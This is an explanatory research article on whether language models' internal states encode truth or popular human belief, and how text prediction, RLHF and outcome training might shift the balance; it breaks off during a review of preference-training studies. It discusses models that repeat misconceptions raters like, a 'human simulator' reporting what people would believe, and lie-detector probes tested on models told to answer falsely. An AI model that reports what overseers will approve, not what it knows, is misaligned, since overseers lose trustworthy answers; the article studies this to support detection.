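# Measuring whether truth features or human-belief features dominate at different stages of language model training

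## The question, the models compared and how their internal states are read

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turn every sentence they process into long lists of numbers, called internal states. Researchers can often tell from these numbers whether the sentence is true, but it is less clear exactly what the numbers track. An example is the sentence "Sugar makes children hyperactive". In a June 2024 YouGov poll on fifty health beliefs, 75% of US adults called this one definitely or probably true. It is false. In *10 myths you may have heard from your parents*, the American hospital group UCHealth points to several studies in which sugar did not make children more hyperactive. The text from which a large model learns almost certainly contains both the belief and the correction. The model's internal state might therefore encode that the sentence is false,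 that people believe it, or both, with one signal stronger than the other. Researchers can try to measure which signal is stronger and whether that depends on how developers trained the model.

The answer matters most where people cannot check a model's output. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human misconceptions, and that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may output errors the raters cannot detect. It proposes looking for the model's knowledge in its internal state instead of its output. But the signal such a method recovers could be popular belief. That would do little harm for the sugar sentence, since anyone can look up the answer. On a question nobody can check, the method would only return what people already think, and it might do damage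 because its agreement with human reviewers would look like independent confirmation.

### What each stage of training rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve a score, and developers change the score from one stage to the next. Lambert (2025) describes the usual sequence of stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later ones.

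Training starts with text prediction, which rewards the model for giving a high probability to the word or word fragment (a token) that actually comes next in a text, whether or not the text is true. This produces a base model. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. The stages after text prediction are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rewards the same kind of prediction on example answers, so that the model learns to reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that human raters prefer, or that a second model fitted to the raters' choices scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains on pairs of better and worse answers without that second model. Reinforcement learning on checked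 outcomes rewards an answer that passes a test, such as a correct final number or a program that runs correctly.

Only the last of these scores measures correctness directly, and it can do so only where a check exists, as in mathematics and code. There is no check that a computer could run on the sugar sentence.

Most finished models are shaped by several training signals. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 10,000 example answers, then built a reward model from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs before a small run of outcome training on roughly 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the order for its reasoning model R1. It ran large-scale outcome training early, then another round of fine-tuning, then a final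 stage that combined checked outcomes with preference rewards. Lambert describes how, by 2026, recipes varied widely and several developers were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one. Some developers also let another AI system, rather than people, choose the better answer for preference training. The labels "RLHF-trained" and "outcome-trained" therefore describe a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, by the signal whose effect is being studied.

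Comparing training stages requires the intermediate checkpoints, but most companies release only the final model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released all of them for models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The Think branch runs from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. A separate branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with variants trained only on mathematics or only on code. The mathematics variant differs from its base model only by outcome training, so comparing the two gives a very clean contrast. The effect of preference training is harder to isolate, because DPO always follows SFT in this family. The later reinforcement learning in the Think branch also includes prompts without a verifiable answer, so the endpoint of that branch mixes several influences.

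### Activations, layers and directions

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a model reads a prompt. The model splits the text into tokens and passes them through several dozen layers. In each layer, it computes an internal state for every token position, using information from earlier positions but not later ones. The answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. The internal state at one layer and one position is called an activation. It is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and has 2,304 entries in the model that *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined.

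A vector of 2,304 numbers marks a point in a 2,304-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is another vector of 2,304 numbers. Multiplying an activation and a direction entry by entry and adding up the products gives the activation's score, which measures how far it lies along that direction. Many researchers work on the assumption that concepts correspond to such directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) states this linear representation hypothesis as a claim that the model's features themselves have an approximately linear structure, which is stronger than saying that linear methods can recover them.

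A linear probe is a classifier built on such a score. The researcher collects activations for statements with known labels, finds a direction that separates the two groups, and sets a threshold. Burns and colleagues pass the score through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so that it reads as a probability. The model's own weights stay as they are. One common recipe for the direction takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

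direction = mean(true) − mean(false)

The threshold then sits halfway between the average scores of the two groups.

Judging a model only by its answers about whether statements are true can make it seem to lack information that its internal states carry. Laubrock compared answers with internal states in six base models and their post-trained versions, using true and false statements with and without negation. Probes recovered the truth at or near the maximum in every model, but the answers of several base models made no use of it. Post-training corrected those answers.

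The choice of layer also affects what a probe measures. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared a general direction, which separates true statements from false ones regardless of phrasing, with a phrasing-dependent direction, which works on affirmative sentences but is reversed on negated ones. At layer 7, the phrasing-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. A probe at layer 7 would therefore rely largely on a mixture of truth and grammar for its accuracy.

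### Why ordinary facts cannot separate truth from belief

A toy example with two dimensions instead of thousands shows the difficulty. The first number in each activation tracks whether a statement is true, and the second tracks whether people believe it. In a "truth-heavy" model, the truth signal is three times as large as the belief signal, and in a "belief-heavy" model the proportions are reversed. For each model, the researcher builds the probe from ordinary facts, here the two sentences about Paris, by subtracting the averages as above. This gives the direction (6, 2) in the truth-heavy model and (2, 6) in the belief-heavy one, with a threshold of zero in both.

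| Statement | Truth-heavy activation | Score | Belief-heavy activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true, believed) | (3, 1) | 20 | (1, 3) | 20 |
| "Paris is in Japan" (false, disbelieved) | (−3, −1) | −20 | (−1, −3) | −20 |
| "Sugar makes children hyperactive" (false, believed) | (−3, 1) | −16 | (−1, 3) | 16 |
| "Sugar leaves children no more active" (true, disbelieved) | (3, −1) | 16 | (1, −3) | −16 |

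The two probes are indistinguishable on the sentences about Paris, which both classify perfectly and with the same margin. They classify the sentences about sugar in opposite ways, and the belief-heavy probe labels the popular falsehood as true.

On ordinary facts, the labels "true" and "people believe it" apply to the same statements, so a researcher who trained a belief probe on these sentences would find the same direction. Neither the training data nor the probe's accuracy can show whether that direction represents truth or belief. More statements of the same kind or a better classifier would not help, because the two labels would still coincide.

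The verdict on sugar does depend on the classifier. Suppose that individual statements in the truth-heavy model scatter around the positions in the table with a standard deviation of 3 along the truth axis and 0.5 along the belief axis. A standard correction, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* applies when measuring accuracy, gives less weight to directions in which statements of the same class vary a lot. Here it changes the probe's direction from (6, 2) to about (0.67, 8) and the score of the sugar falsehood from −16 to +6, so the probe's output now matches popular belief, even though the model and labels are the same. A claim that one signal is stronger must therefore specify whether strength means size or reliability, and two checkpoints are comparable only if their probes are fitted in the same way.

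Something similar has already happened with real probes, though with a property other than belief. *How High Is 0.6?*, a 2026 study of baselines for probing, re-examined the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. One was trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on sentences of the form "x is smaller than y". Its accuracy was 7% in a model with 13 billion weights, far worse than guessing, and 55% in a model with 70 billion. True statements name the bigger number first in the "larger" sentences and second in the "smaller" ones. The probe in the 13-billion-weight model had presumably learned to detect the order of the numbers rather than truth.

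That failure is not typical. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also trained classifiers on the wording of the statements alone, without any model activations, and these did little better than chance on most of the true/false datasets. When trained on both kinds of number comparison and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier reached 49% accuracy, while the published probes reached 97% in both models. Truth probes evidently detect something beyond wording. That could still be popular belief, because someone who answered according to what most people think about Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers would pass the same test.

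The same limit applies to comparisons across training stages. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the truth directions in base, SFT and fully post-trained models were highly similar. They deliberately used simple, unambiguous statements, many of the form "The city of X is in Y". A human-belief direction shared by all the checkpoints would have produced the same similarity.

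### The question in testable form

Statements on which fact and popular belief disagree can distinguish truth features from human-belief features, provided that someone has measured the belief. A well-known myth may not be widely believed. For example, the claim that shaved hair grows back thicker is often cited as a popular falsehood, but only about one in five UK adults believed it in the survey for *Mythbusters*, a report by the British insurer AXA Health. If most of the others reject the claim, a probe that tracks majority opinion in that population would correctly label it false. The sugar claim is the better test because 75% of Americans believe it.

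The experiment compares a base model with checkpoints that descend from it, one trained on human preferences and another on checked outcomes. Each model gets its own probe, built from ordinary facts with the same recipe and at a comparable layer. The probe then scores true statements that most people reject and false statements that most people accept. If the true statements score higher, truth dominates in that checkpoint; if they score lower, belief does, though the exact definitions need more care than this. In the toy example, the difference is 32 points in favour of truth in one model and 32 points in favour of belief in the other. The experiment tests whether this difference changes more with the training objective than with the choice of statements or probe. Burns has conjectured that a sufficiently capable model would carry both signals, but no published experiment appears to have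 run the whole comparison.

Researchers use three methods to study a model's internal states. A linear probe, trained on labelled examples, measures how accurately a property can be read from the activations. Unsupervised consistency methods, of which Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search (CCS) is the best known, use no labels. They look for a direction that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores, which shows what researchers find when they haven't specified truth or belief in advance. Activation steering adds a direction to the activations while the model is running and records how the output changes, which tests whether the model uses the signal.

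## What counts as a truth feature, a human-belief feature and dominance

On ordinary facts, truth coincides with other properties besides popular belief. Researchers need settled, unambiguous claims to train and test a probe, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that such claims are usually also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists.

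### Six properties a probe might track

Six properties matter for a comparison of training stages:

- the fact, meaning whether the statement is true;
- the model's default belief, meaning the position it consistently takes as an ordinary assistant;
- popular belief, meaning what most people in a given population think;
- rater approval, meaning whether the person scoring the answer would like it to contain the statement;
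- the text majority, meaning whether most training text on the subject asserts the statement;
- the character's belief, meaning what the character that the model is simulating would accept.

All six properties hold for the statement "Paris is in France." In each row of the following table, one property differs from the other five, so any two properties differ in at least one row.

| Statement | Fact | Default belief | Most people | Rater | Most text | Character |
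|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sting is a police officer" | no | **yes** | no | no | no | no |
| "Sugar makes children hyperactive" | no | no | **yes** | no | no | no |
| "Publishers reject most first novels" | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| "Santa Claus lives at the North Pole" | no | no | no | no | **yes** | no |
| "The Sun travels around the Earth" | no | no | no | no | no | **yes** |

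Only the popularity of the sugar claim comes from a poll, and most of the other entries are plausible assumptions. The Sting example is from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), where a language model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer is a police officer (his band was called The Police). The rater of the third statement is an author who has just finished a manuscript and wants encouragement. Stories present Santa's address as fact, although the adults who write them know it isn't real. The character is an astronomer of Ptolemy's school in the last row and a well-informed narrator in the other rows.

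A model learns about facts only through its training data and rewards, so its internal states can match the facts only where training gave it the means to work them out. Within that limit, a truth feature is a direction in those states that separates true statements from false ones when both are equally widely believed, while a human-belief feature separates statements by how widely they are believed when they are equally true. Popular belief is closely related to what raters approve of and what most of the training text says, so an apparent human-belief feature may represent one of those instead.

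### How agreement with the majority can produce a truth signal

A linear truth signal can arise just from agreement with most of the training data. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues showed this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* with a very small model. They trained it on sequences of four symbols consisting of a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. "Correct" meant only that the attribute was the one that appeared most often with the subject in training.

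Because the two halves of a sequence were either both correct or both random, a wrong attribute in the first half warned the model not to trust its memory in the second. The value of this warning can be calculated. If a share ρ of the sequences is correct and there are very many possible attributes, then knowing which kind of sequence it is reading saves the model, on average,

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

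bits when it predicts the last symbol. The saving is one bit if half the sequences are correct, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even that was enough. With 512 subjects and 99% correct sequences, the model memorised the attributes within about 1,000 training batches. A linear separation between correct and random sequences appeared much later, after about 7,500 batches.

The separation came from comparing memory with input. In the simplified model that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed mathematically, the internal state contains the attribute retrieved from memory minus the attribute in the input, along with a similar pair of terms for the subject. These terms partly cancel when the two attributes match, so the vector is shorter than when they differ. The model then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

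This mechanism doesn't require the most frequent attribute to be true. If the training data asserted the sugar claim more often than they denied it, the same comparison would mark the denial as the mismatch. However, the experiment never included a popular falsehood, because its errors were random. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real-world false claims follow patterns, and they regard their mechanism as one of several ways a truth signal could arise.

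They also tested a prediction of the account on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The correct completion of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. So a much larger model also adjusts its predictions to the truthfulness of the preceding text, but this result does not show whether it distinguishes true from false text by majority agreement or by something better.

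### Default belief and role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the position it consistently takes as a helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie. To apply this definition, they sampled five answers to each question under a plain assistant instruction and discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. They also instructed three models to play 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The dataset contains 8,916 answers, half from the assistant and half from the characters.

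They then tested whether existing truth and lie probes rank the assistant's answers above the characters'. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen truthful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the instruction that had produced each answer still appeared above it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction.

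For a stricter test, von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer under the character's instruction. One probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44. A probe trained on simple factual statements in chat format still scored 0.89, but it scored only 0.105 on questions where the true answer broke an instruction. In one example, the answer to 7 + 6 had to be in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". The probe nearly always rated the wrong answer in the right format higher. Human raters usually reward answers that follow instructions, so the readings of a probe with this fault could easily change after RLHF for reasons unrelated to popular belief.

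Adding training questions whose instructions required a wrong answer largely removed the fault, and the new probe reached 0.976 on the stricter role-play test. There are probably more such confounds. On Gemma 4, a model from Google, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confounds but only 0.17 on the stricter role-play test.

These results separate the default belief from the character's belief and from obedience, but not from the truth, because the filter removed every question the assistant got wrong. They also provide little evidence about popular belief, since most people today agree with the assistant about the shape of the Earth and the moon landing.

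### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions under which an internal signal deserves to be called a belief. All four come in degrees.

Accuracy requires the signal to be right on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would excuse a model misled by its training data, but rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably hold after reading most of the good text on the internet. A model that had mostly read the popular misconception about sugar might be reasonable in accepting it, but its signal would still be inaccurate.

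Coherence requires consistent readings across paraphrases, negations and combinations of statements. Popular belief nearly meets this condition, because if most people accept a claim, most also reject its negation. But it can fail on conjunctions, because when 60% of people believe each of two claims, as few as 20% may believe both. Combined statements might therefore help identify a human-belief feature, although a model could also store a smoothed version of public opinion that stays consistent on conjunctions.

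Uniformity requires the same direction to work across subject areas, such as geography and medicine. Researchers can then apply a probe to questions they cannot check, but a human-belief feature could be just as uniform.

Use requires the model to rely on the signal when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If pushing its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. A model might also use a human-belief feature, for example to predict what people will write.

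The criteria can show that a signal counts as a belief, but not which of two signals is stronger. Accuracy is the only criterion that directly separates truth from popular belief, and it does so only on statements where the two differ. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that beliefs remain stable while training changes the weights, so a signal that meets the criteria in the base model has to be tested again at each later checkpoint.

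### Three senses of dominance

A checkpoint may well contain both features. One of them can then dominate in three senses:

- decodability: a probe trained with labels reads it more accurately;
- salience: a method that nobody has told what to look for, such as CCS or a search for the largest pattern in the activations, finds it more readily;
- causal use: changing it has a larger effect on the model's output.

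A feature can be more decodable than another but less salient. As an invented example, suppose the truth signal is +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the belief signal is +3 or −3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A probe can read truth almost without error and belief with about 98% accuracy, so truth is more decodable. But if all four combinations of truth and belief are equally common, belief accounts for 92% of the variation in the activations, so it is far more salient.

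The model's later layers determine which signal it uses, even when the activations at the probed layer are the same. Suppose the later layers calculate 4 × truth + belief, and the model answers "true" if the result is positive. The sugar claim has average signals of −1 for truth and +3 for belief, so the result is −4 + 3 = −1 and the model calls it false. If the later layers calculate 2 × truth + belief instead, the result is +1 and the model calls it true. If the weight on truth is zero, truth can still be decoded perfectly but doesn't affect the answer.

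Unused information can easily remain in a model, because each layer adds its results to the existing vector and largely leaves the earlier contents in place. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations do not contain the information.

Decodability needs a baseline even as a measure of available information, such as the wording classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?*. On the number comparisons where the truth probe failed in the smaller model, the wording classifier got every answer wrong, so the probe did little better than wording alone would. Popular falsehoods may also have recognisable wording, so a study of truth and belief needs a separate baseline for each.

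Comparing two probe accuracies is also risky. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examines a speech model in which probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. It warns against concluding that speaker identity shapes the model's internal state more, because the two scores have no common scale. By the same reasoning, accuracies of 95% for truth and 85% for popular belief would not establish that truth is the stronger signal.

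In real language models, a probe can decode truth from features that have little effect on the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions incorrectly. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked these by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of the statements. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features affected the probe's output much more than the shared ones did.

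The probe's direction was still relevant to the model, since removing the whole direction changed 18% of the answers. But the features with the most weight in the probe were not the ones that mattered most to the model. The experiment covers one model and essentially one layer.

A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the internal states at the objects' positions changed the count, although probes could recover little information about the count from those states. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but replacing the states there had no effect. A weak probe result for popular belief would therefore not prove that a model doesn't use it.

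### The two-by-two design and the truth-belief difference

To separate truth from popular belief, researchers can sort statements into four groups: true and believed, true and disbelieved, false and believed, and false and disbelieved. They can then compute a truth direction by subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones, first among believed statements and then among disbelieved ones, and averaging the two differences. They can compute a human-belief direction in the same way, subtracting the average activation of disbelieved statements from that of believed ones, first among true statements and then among false ones.

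Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a similar design with the beliefs of historical characters. For Charles Darwin, for example, they collected true and false claims that he would have accepted, and true and false claims that he would have rejected. One falsehood he would have accepted is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The direction that separated accepted from rejected falsehoods was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so a model can represent what a character would endorse separately from truth.

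When the model was not playing a character, both kinds of falsehood received nearly the same truth score. A truth feature would produce this result, but so would a feature for present-day popular belief, because people today mostly reject both kinds. To tell the two features apart, the experiment would have to include current misconceptions whose popularity has been measured.

The probe built from ordinary facts assigns each statement a score s. Let T be 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and H be 1 for believed statements and 0 for disbelieved ones. The regression

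s = a + bT·T + bH·H

estimates how much truth (bT) and popular belief (bH) each add to the score, starting from a baseline a. If all four groups contain the same number of statements, T and H are uncorrelated, and least squares gives simple differences between averages. With TB, TD, FB and FD for the mean scores of true-believed, true-disbelieved, false-believed and false-disbelieved statements, these are:

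bT = ½[(TB + TD) − (FB + FD)]

bH = ½[(TB + FB) − (TD + FD)]

In the subtraction bT − bH, TB and FD cancel, and TD and −FB each appear twice with a factor of one half. This leaves

bT − bH = TD − FB.

The truth-belief difference is therefore the mean score of true but disbelieved statements (TD) minus the mean score of false but believed ones (FB). As in the sugar example, a positive value favours truth. If the groups differ in size, the difference from the regression may not equal TD − FB, but researchers can still calculate TD − FB directly from the group averages.

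The following scores are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Checkpoint | TB | TD | FB | FD | bT | bH | bT − bH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.495 | 0.345 | +0.15 |
| RLHF-trained | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Outcome-trained | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.22 | +0.44 |

In this invented case, truth has slightly more influence than popular belief in the base model, less after RLHF, and clearly more after outcome training. A test that used only ordinary facts would miss the change. Ordinary facts belong to the groups TB and FD, and adding the two formulas gives the sum of the two influences, bT + bH = TB − FD, which is 0.88 for both the RLHF-trained and the outcome-trained checkpoint. The difference between the influences has to be measured on divergent statements.

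A probe that spreads its scores more widely will produce a larger difference, so Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled each probe to make ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. The difference also compares the two groups only with each other, not with the probe's threshold. Mean scores of 0.80 and 0.65 would give the same +0.15 as the base model in the table, even though a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would typically label both groups as true.

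The truth-belief difference measures which property, truth or human belief, a probe relies on when its training labels fit both. It does not exactly match any one of the three senses of dominance, because it mixes the size of the signals with their reliability and does not measure causal use.

The variable H may also reflect other influences. Popular claims probably appear more often in training text, and raters who share a misconception may approve of it. Researchers can add frequency in training text or rater approval to the regression if they can measure it and the statements include cases where it differs from popular belief.

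### Statements whose answer the model does not know

If a model has never learned that the sugar claim is false, it has no truth signal for that claim, so its score may simply follow popular belief. Suppose the truth-belief difference is +0.4 on statements whose answer a model knows and −0.4 on the others. A checkpoint that knows 60% of the answers has an overall difference of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.08, and one that knows 90% has +0.32. Truth would appear to have become much more dominant, although the model had only learned more facts. Researchers therefore have to set aside statements whose answer the model doesn't know.

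When a probe can only classify statements as true or false, a low truth score may mean that the model has no settled answer, rather than that it represents the statement as false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither in 16 open models. They found a distinct internal signal for the third class, and that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

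Deciding what a model knows is circular, however, because every test relies on the outputs or internal states under investigation. The obvious test is to ask the model and keep the statements it judges correctly, much as von Klinski and colleagues did. That suited their purpose of testing whether probes recover knowledge that the assistant demonstrably has, but here it could remove the most important evidence. If RLHF taught a model to repeat the sugar claim because raters like it, the model would fail the test and the researcher would discard the statement as unknown. The remaining statements would then make truth look more dominant than it is.

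The model's confidence in its answers is not a good substitute. Cho, Wu and colleagues (*The Confidence Manifold*, 2026) note that models assert misconceptions such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney" as fluently as facts. Across 11 models, internal probes were far better than output-based measures at detecting errors on misconceptions, but no better on standard questions. Confidence is therefore least informative on misconceptions, which the comparison needs.

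Selecting statements with a truth probe has the opposite problem, because it keeps the ones where the truth signal is already strong. The two filters would also select different sets of statements. Liu and colleagues found that direct questions and probes often succeeded on different items in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and that combining the methods improved accuracy in four of six comparisons.

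A less direct test is to ask the model about the evidence instead of the disputed claim. For sugar, the question could be whether children behaved differently in experiments that compared sugar with a sugar-free substitute. A model that answers correctly has the information needed to reject the popular claim, even if it endorses that claim when asked directly. This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because training that favours popular answers may also affect the answer about the experiments.

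## Why the training signal might change which feature dominates

In the invented scores above, the truth-belief difference turned negative after RLHF and grew after outcome training. A plausible argument about rewards predicts that pattern, but it assumes that the model already has both features.

### Burns's conjecture

In 2022, Collin Burns, one of the researchers behind CCS, conjectured that the language models of the time represented only, very roughly, "what a human would say is true", and that a model with much more knowledge than people would also represent what it "thinks is actually true".

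Burns's reasoning starts from a prompt that lists very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer. The model has the knowledge to answer them, but no human does. Burns expected a good text predictor to continue the list with more correct answers, because the earlier ones suggest a well-informed writer. To do so, the model would need an internal estimate of whether an answer is correct, and that estimate could not come from human opinion. He gave his hypothesis a probability of about 75–80%, including cases where bringing out the feature would require a prompt or a small change in training.

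Burns also expected a model to have few truth-like features, meaning directions that classify a statement and its negation oppositely. Representing whether a claim is true and whether people would think so may help a model with a random question, but representing whether Bill Gates would think so would hardly help. Burns imagined that one to three more bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, would usually identify the model's own view. One way to choose would be to use questions on which people have no opinion.

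Critics doubted that there would be so few. Language models are good at role-play, so they may represent the views of many kinds of people, and these views overlap and conflict in complicated ways.

This objection also has a mathematical version. Suppose a model stores three unrelated facts on three separate axes, with +1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. The direction (1, 1, 1) gives every fact a positive score and every negation a negative one. The direction (1, −1, 1) also gives each fact and its negation opposite scores, but it gets the second fact backwards. There are 2³ = 8 such directions for three facts, and the number doubles with each additional fact. A real model is unlikely to store facts like this, but it might well store them in groups, such as the claims that supporters of one political party accept, and the groups can be combined in many ways. But these directions are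 all mixtures of the same few axes, so the model wouldn't have to compute each one separately.

Another objection came from a researcher who replied to Burns, agreeing that the hard-question prompt would probably work but doubting that it settled the matter. The researcher thought the crucial question was whether "report the truth" is a simpler rule for a model to learn than "use your knowledge to give whatever answer minimises the loss" (the error score that training reduces). The researcher still thought the odds were better than even that truth would be the simpler rule, at least for some time after models pass human level.

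*Answering Questions Honestly Given World Model Mismatches* describes how the wrong rule could be the simpler one. An AI system may not use human concepts such as "tree" internally. To answer a question about trees, it could generate the video that a camera would record and then work out what a person watching it would conclude. This gives the right answer unless the video is misleading. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of proposals for getting AI systems to report what they know, calls such a system a human simulator. A direct translator instead reports the system's own knowledge. The review treats it as a serious possibility that the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator.

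### The argument from rewards

The argument that training changes which feature dominates has five premises:

1. The base model has both a truth feature and a human-belief feature.
2. Text prediction rewards reproducing human errors.
3. Human approval rewards agreeing with the raters.
4. Checked outcomes reward being right.
5. Training strengthens whichever feature leads to reward.

If all five premises are true, popular-belief features should become stronger relative to truth features during RLHF and weaker relative to them during outcome training. Burns and colleagues used the premises about prediction and approval to motivate CCS.

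One premise is that **both features exist**. If Burns was right about the models of 2022, they had no truth feature, so outcome training would have had to create one instead of strengthening it. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a method that draws skills out of a base model without human labels. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a misconception, the method did about as well as training on human labels. This is some evidence that base models have the necessary information, since they seem to contain much of what it takes to reject popular errors. But that information may not lie along a single direction, and the result doesn't show whether a separate human-belief feature exists.

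Text prediction rewards a model for reproducing human errors only where the text contains them. A parent's forum post about a birthday party might blame sugar for the children's hyperactivity, while a summary of the experiments would report that sugar doesn't cause it. Truth and human-belief features are therefore both useful for prediction. This gives a reason to expect both in a base model, but no clear reason to expect the human-belief feature to dominate.

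**Training on raters' approval rewards agreement with raters.** Suppose raters were a random sample of the US public and always preferred the answer that matched their own opinion. An answer endorsing the sugar claim would win about 75% of comparisons. If more than a third of the believers looked the claim up and changed their minds, that answer would win less than half the time, and the reward would favour the truth. For the less popular myth about shaved hair, the true answer would probably win even if nobody checked. Raters who recognise a famous misconception may also penalise it heavily. Preference training should therefore favour popular belief mainly on errors that most raters share and don't think to check.

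**Outcome-based training rewards correct answers.** Answers can be checked reliably in mathematics and code, but popular belief is seldom wrong there in a way that matters. There are exceptions, such as the problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Training on such problems rewards a model for resisting a tempting answer, which may or may not carry over to claims such as that sugar makes children hyperactive.

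Outside mathematics and code, answers are usually checked against a key written by people. If the key contains a popular error, training rewards that error. Suppose this happens on 30% of the questions where the truth and popular belief differ. Then 70% of those questions push the model towards truth and 30% push it towards belief, so the net push towards truth is less than half as strong as intended. A remark quoted in *AI 43: Functional Discoveries* suggests that even a model with no intention to deceive might learn to predict what people would think the answer is, given all the checks available to them, and that flaws in the labels would make this more likely.

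**Training strengthens the rewarded feature.** A toy model shows when this happens. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let b be +1 for believed statements and −1 for disbelieved ones. The model calls a statement true if

z = u·t + v·b

is positive, where u and v are the weights on truth and belief. Each training step moves z towards the rewarded answer by changing u in proportion to t and v in proportion to b.

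For "Paris is in France", t and b are both +1, so u and v rise by the same amount. They also rise equally for "Paris is in Japan", because the rewarded answer is "false" and both signals are −1. Only a divergent statement changes the gap between u and v. If the reward favours calling the sugar claim false, u rises and v falls, and the reverse happens if it favours calling the claim true. In a training set of 10,000 questions with 100 divergent ones, the other 9,900 leave the gap unchanged. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* similarly argues that if the questioner's list of answers contains no mistakes, training does not favour a model that reports the truth over one that reports what the questioner thinks is true.

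This conclusion weakens if training can also change the size of the signals. Each signal's influence is its size times its weight, and each training step on an ordinary fact increases that influence in proportion to size² + weight². If both signals have size 1, but truth has weight 2 and belief has weight 1, truth gains 5 units for every 2 that belief gains. Training on ordinary facts could therefore widen an existing lead. Outcome training on mathematics might strengthen popular belief if belief started ahead.

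The standard RLHF objective also penalises a model when the probabilities it gives to answers drift from those of the SFT model. This favours small changes, and giving more weight to an existing feature may be a smaller change than building or erasing one.

### Answers after preference training

The best-known evidence of harm to truthfulness comes from small, older models. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, and Meta's Llama-7B. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train each model on the preferred responses from about 100,000 comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset. Starting from each SFT checkpoint, they then ran two separate kinds of preference training, DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. The reward model agreed with held-out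 human preferences 69% of the time.

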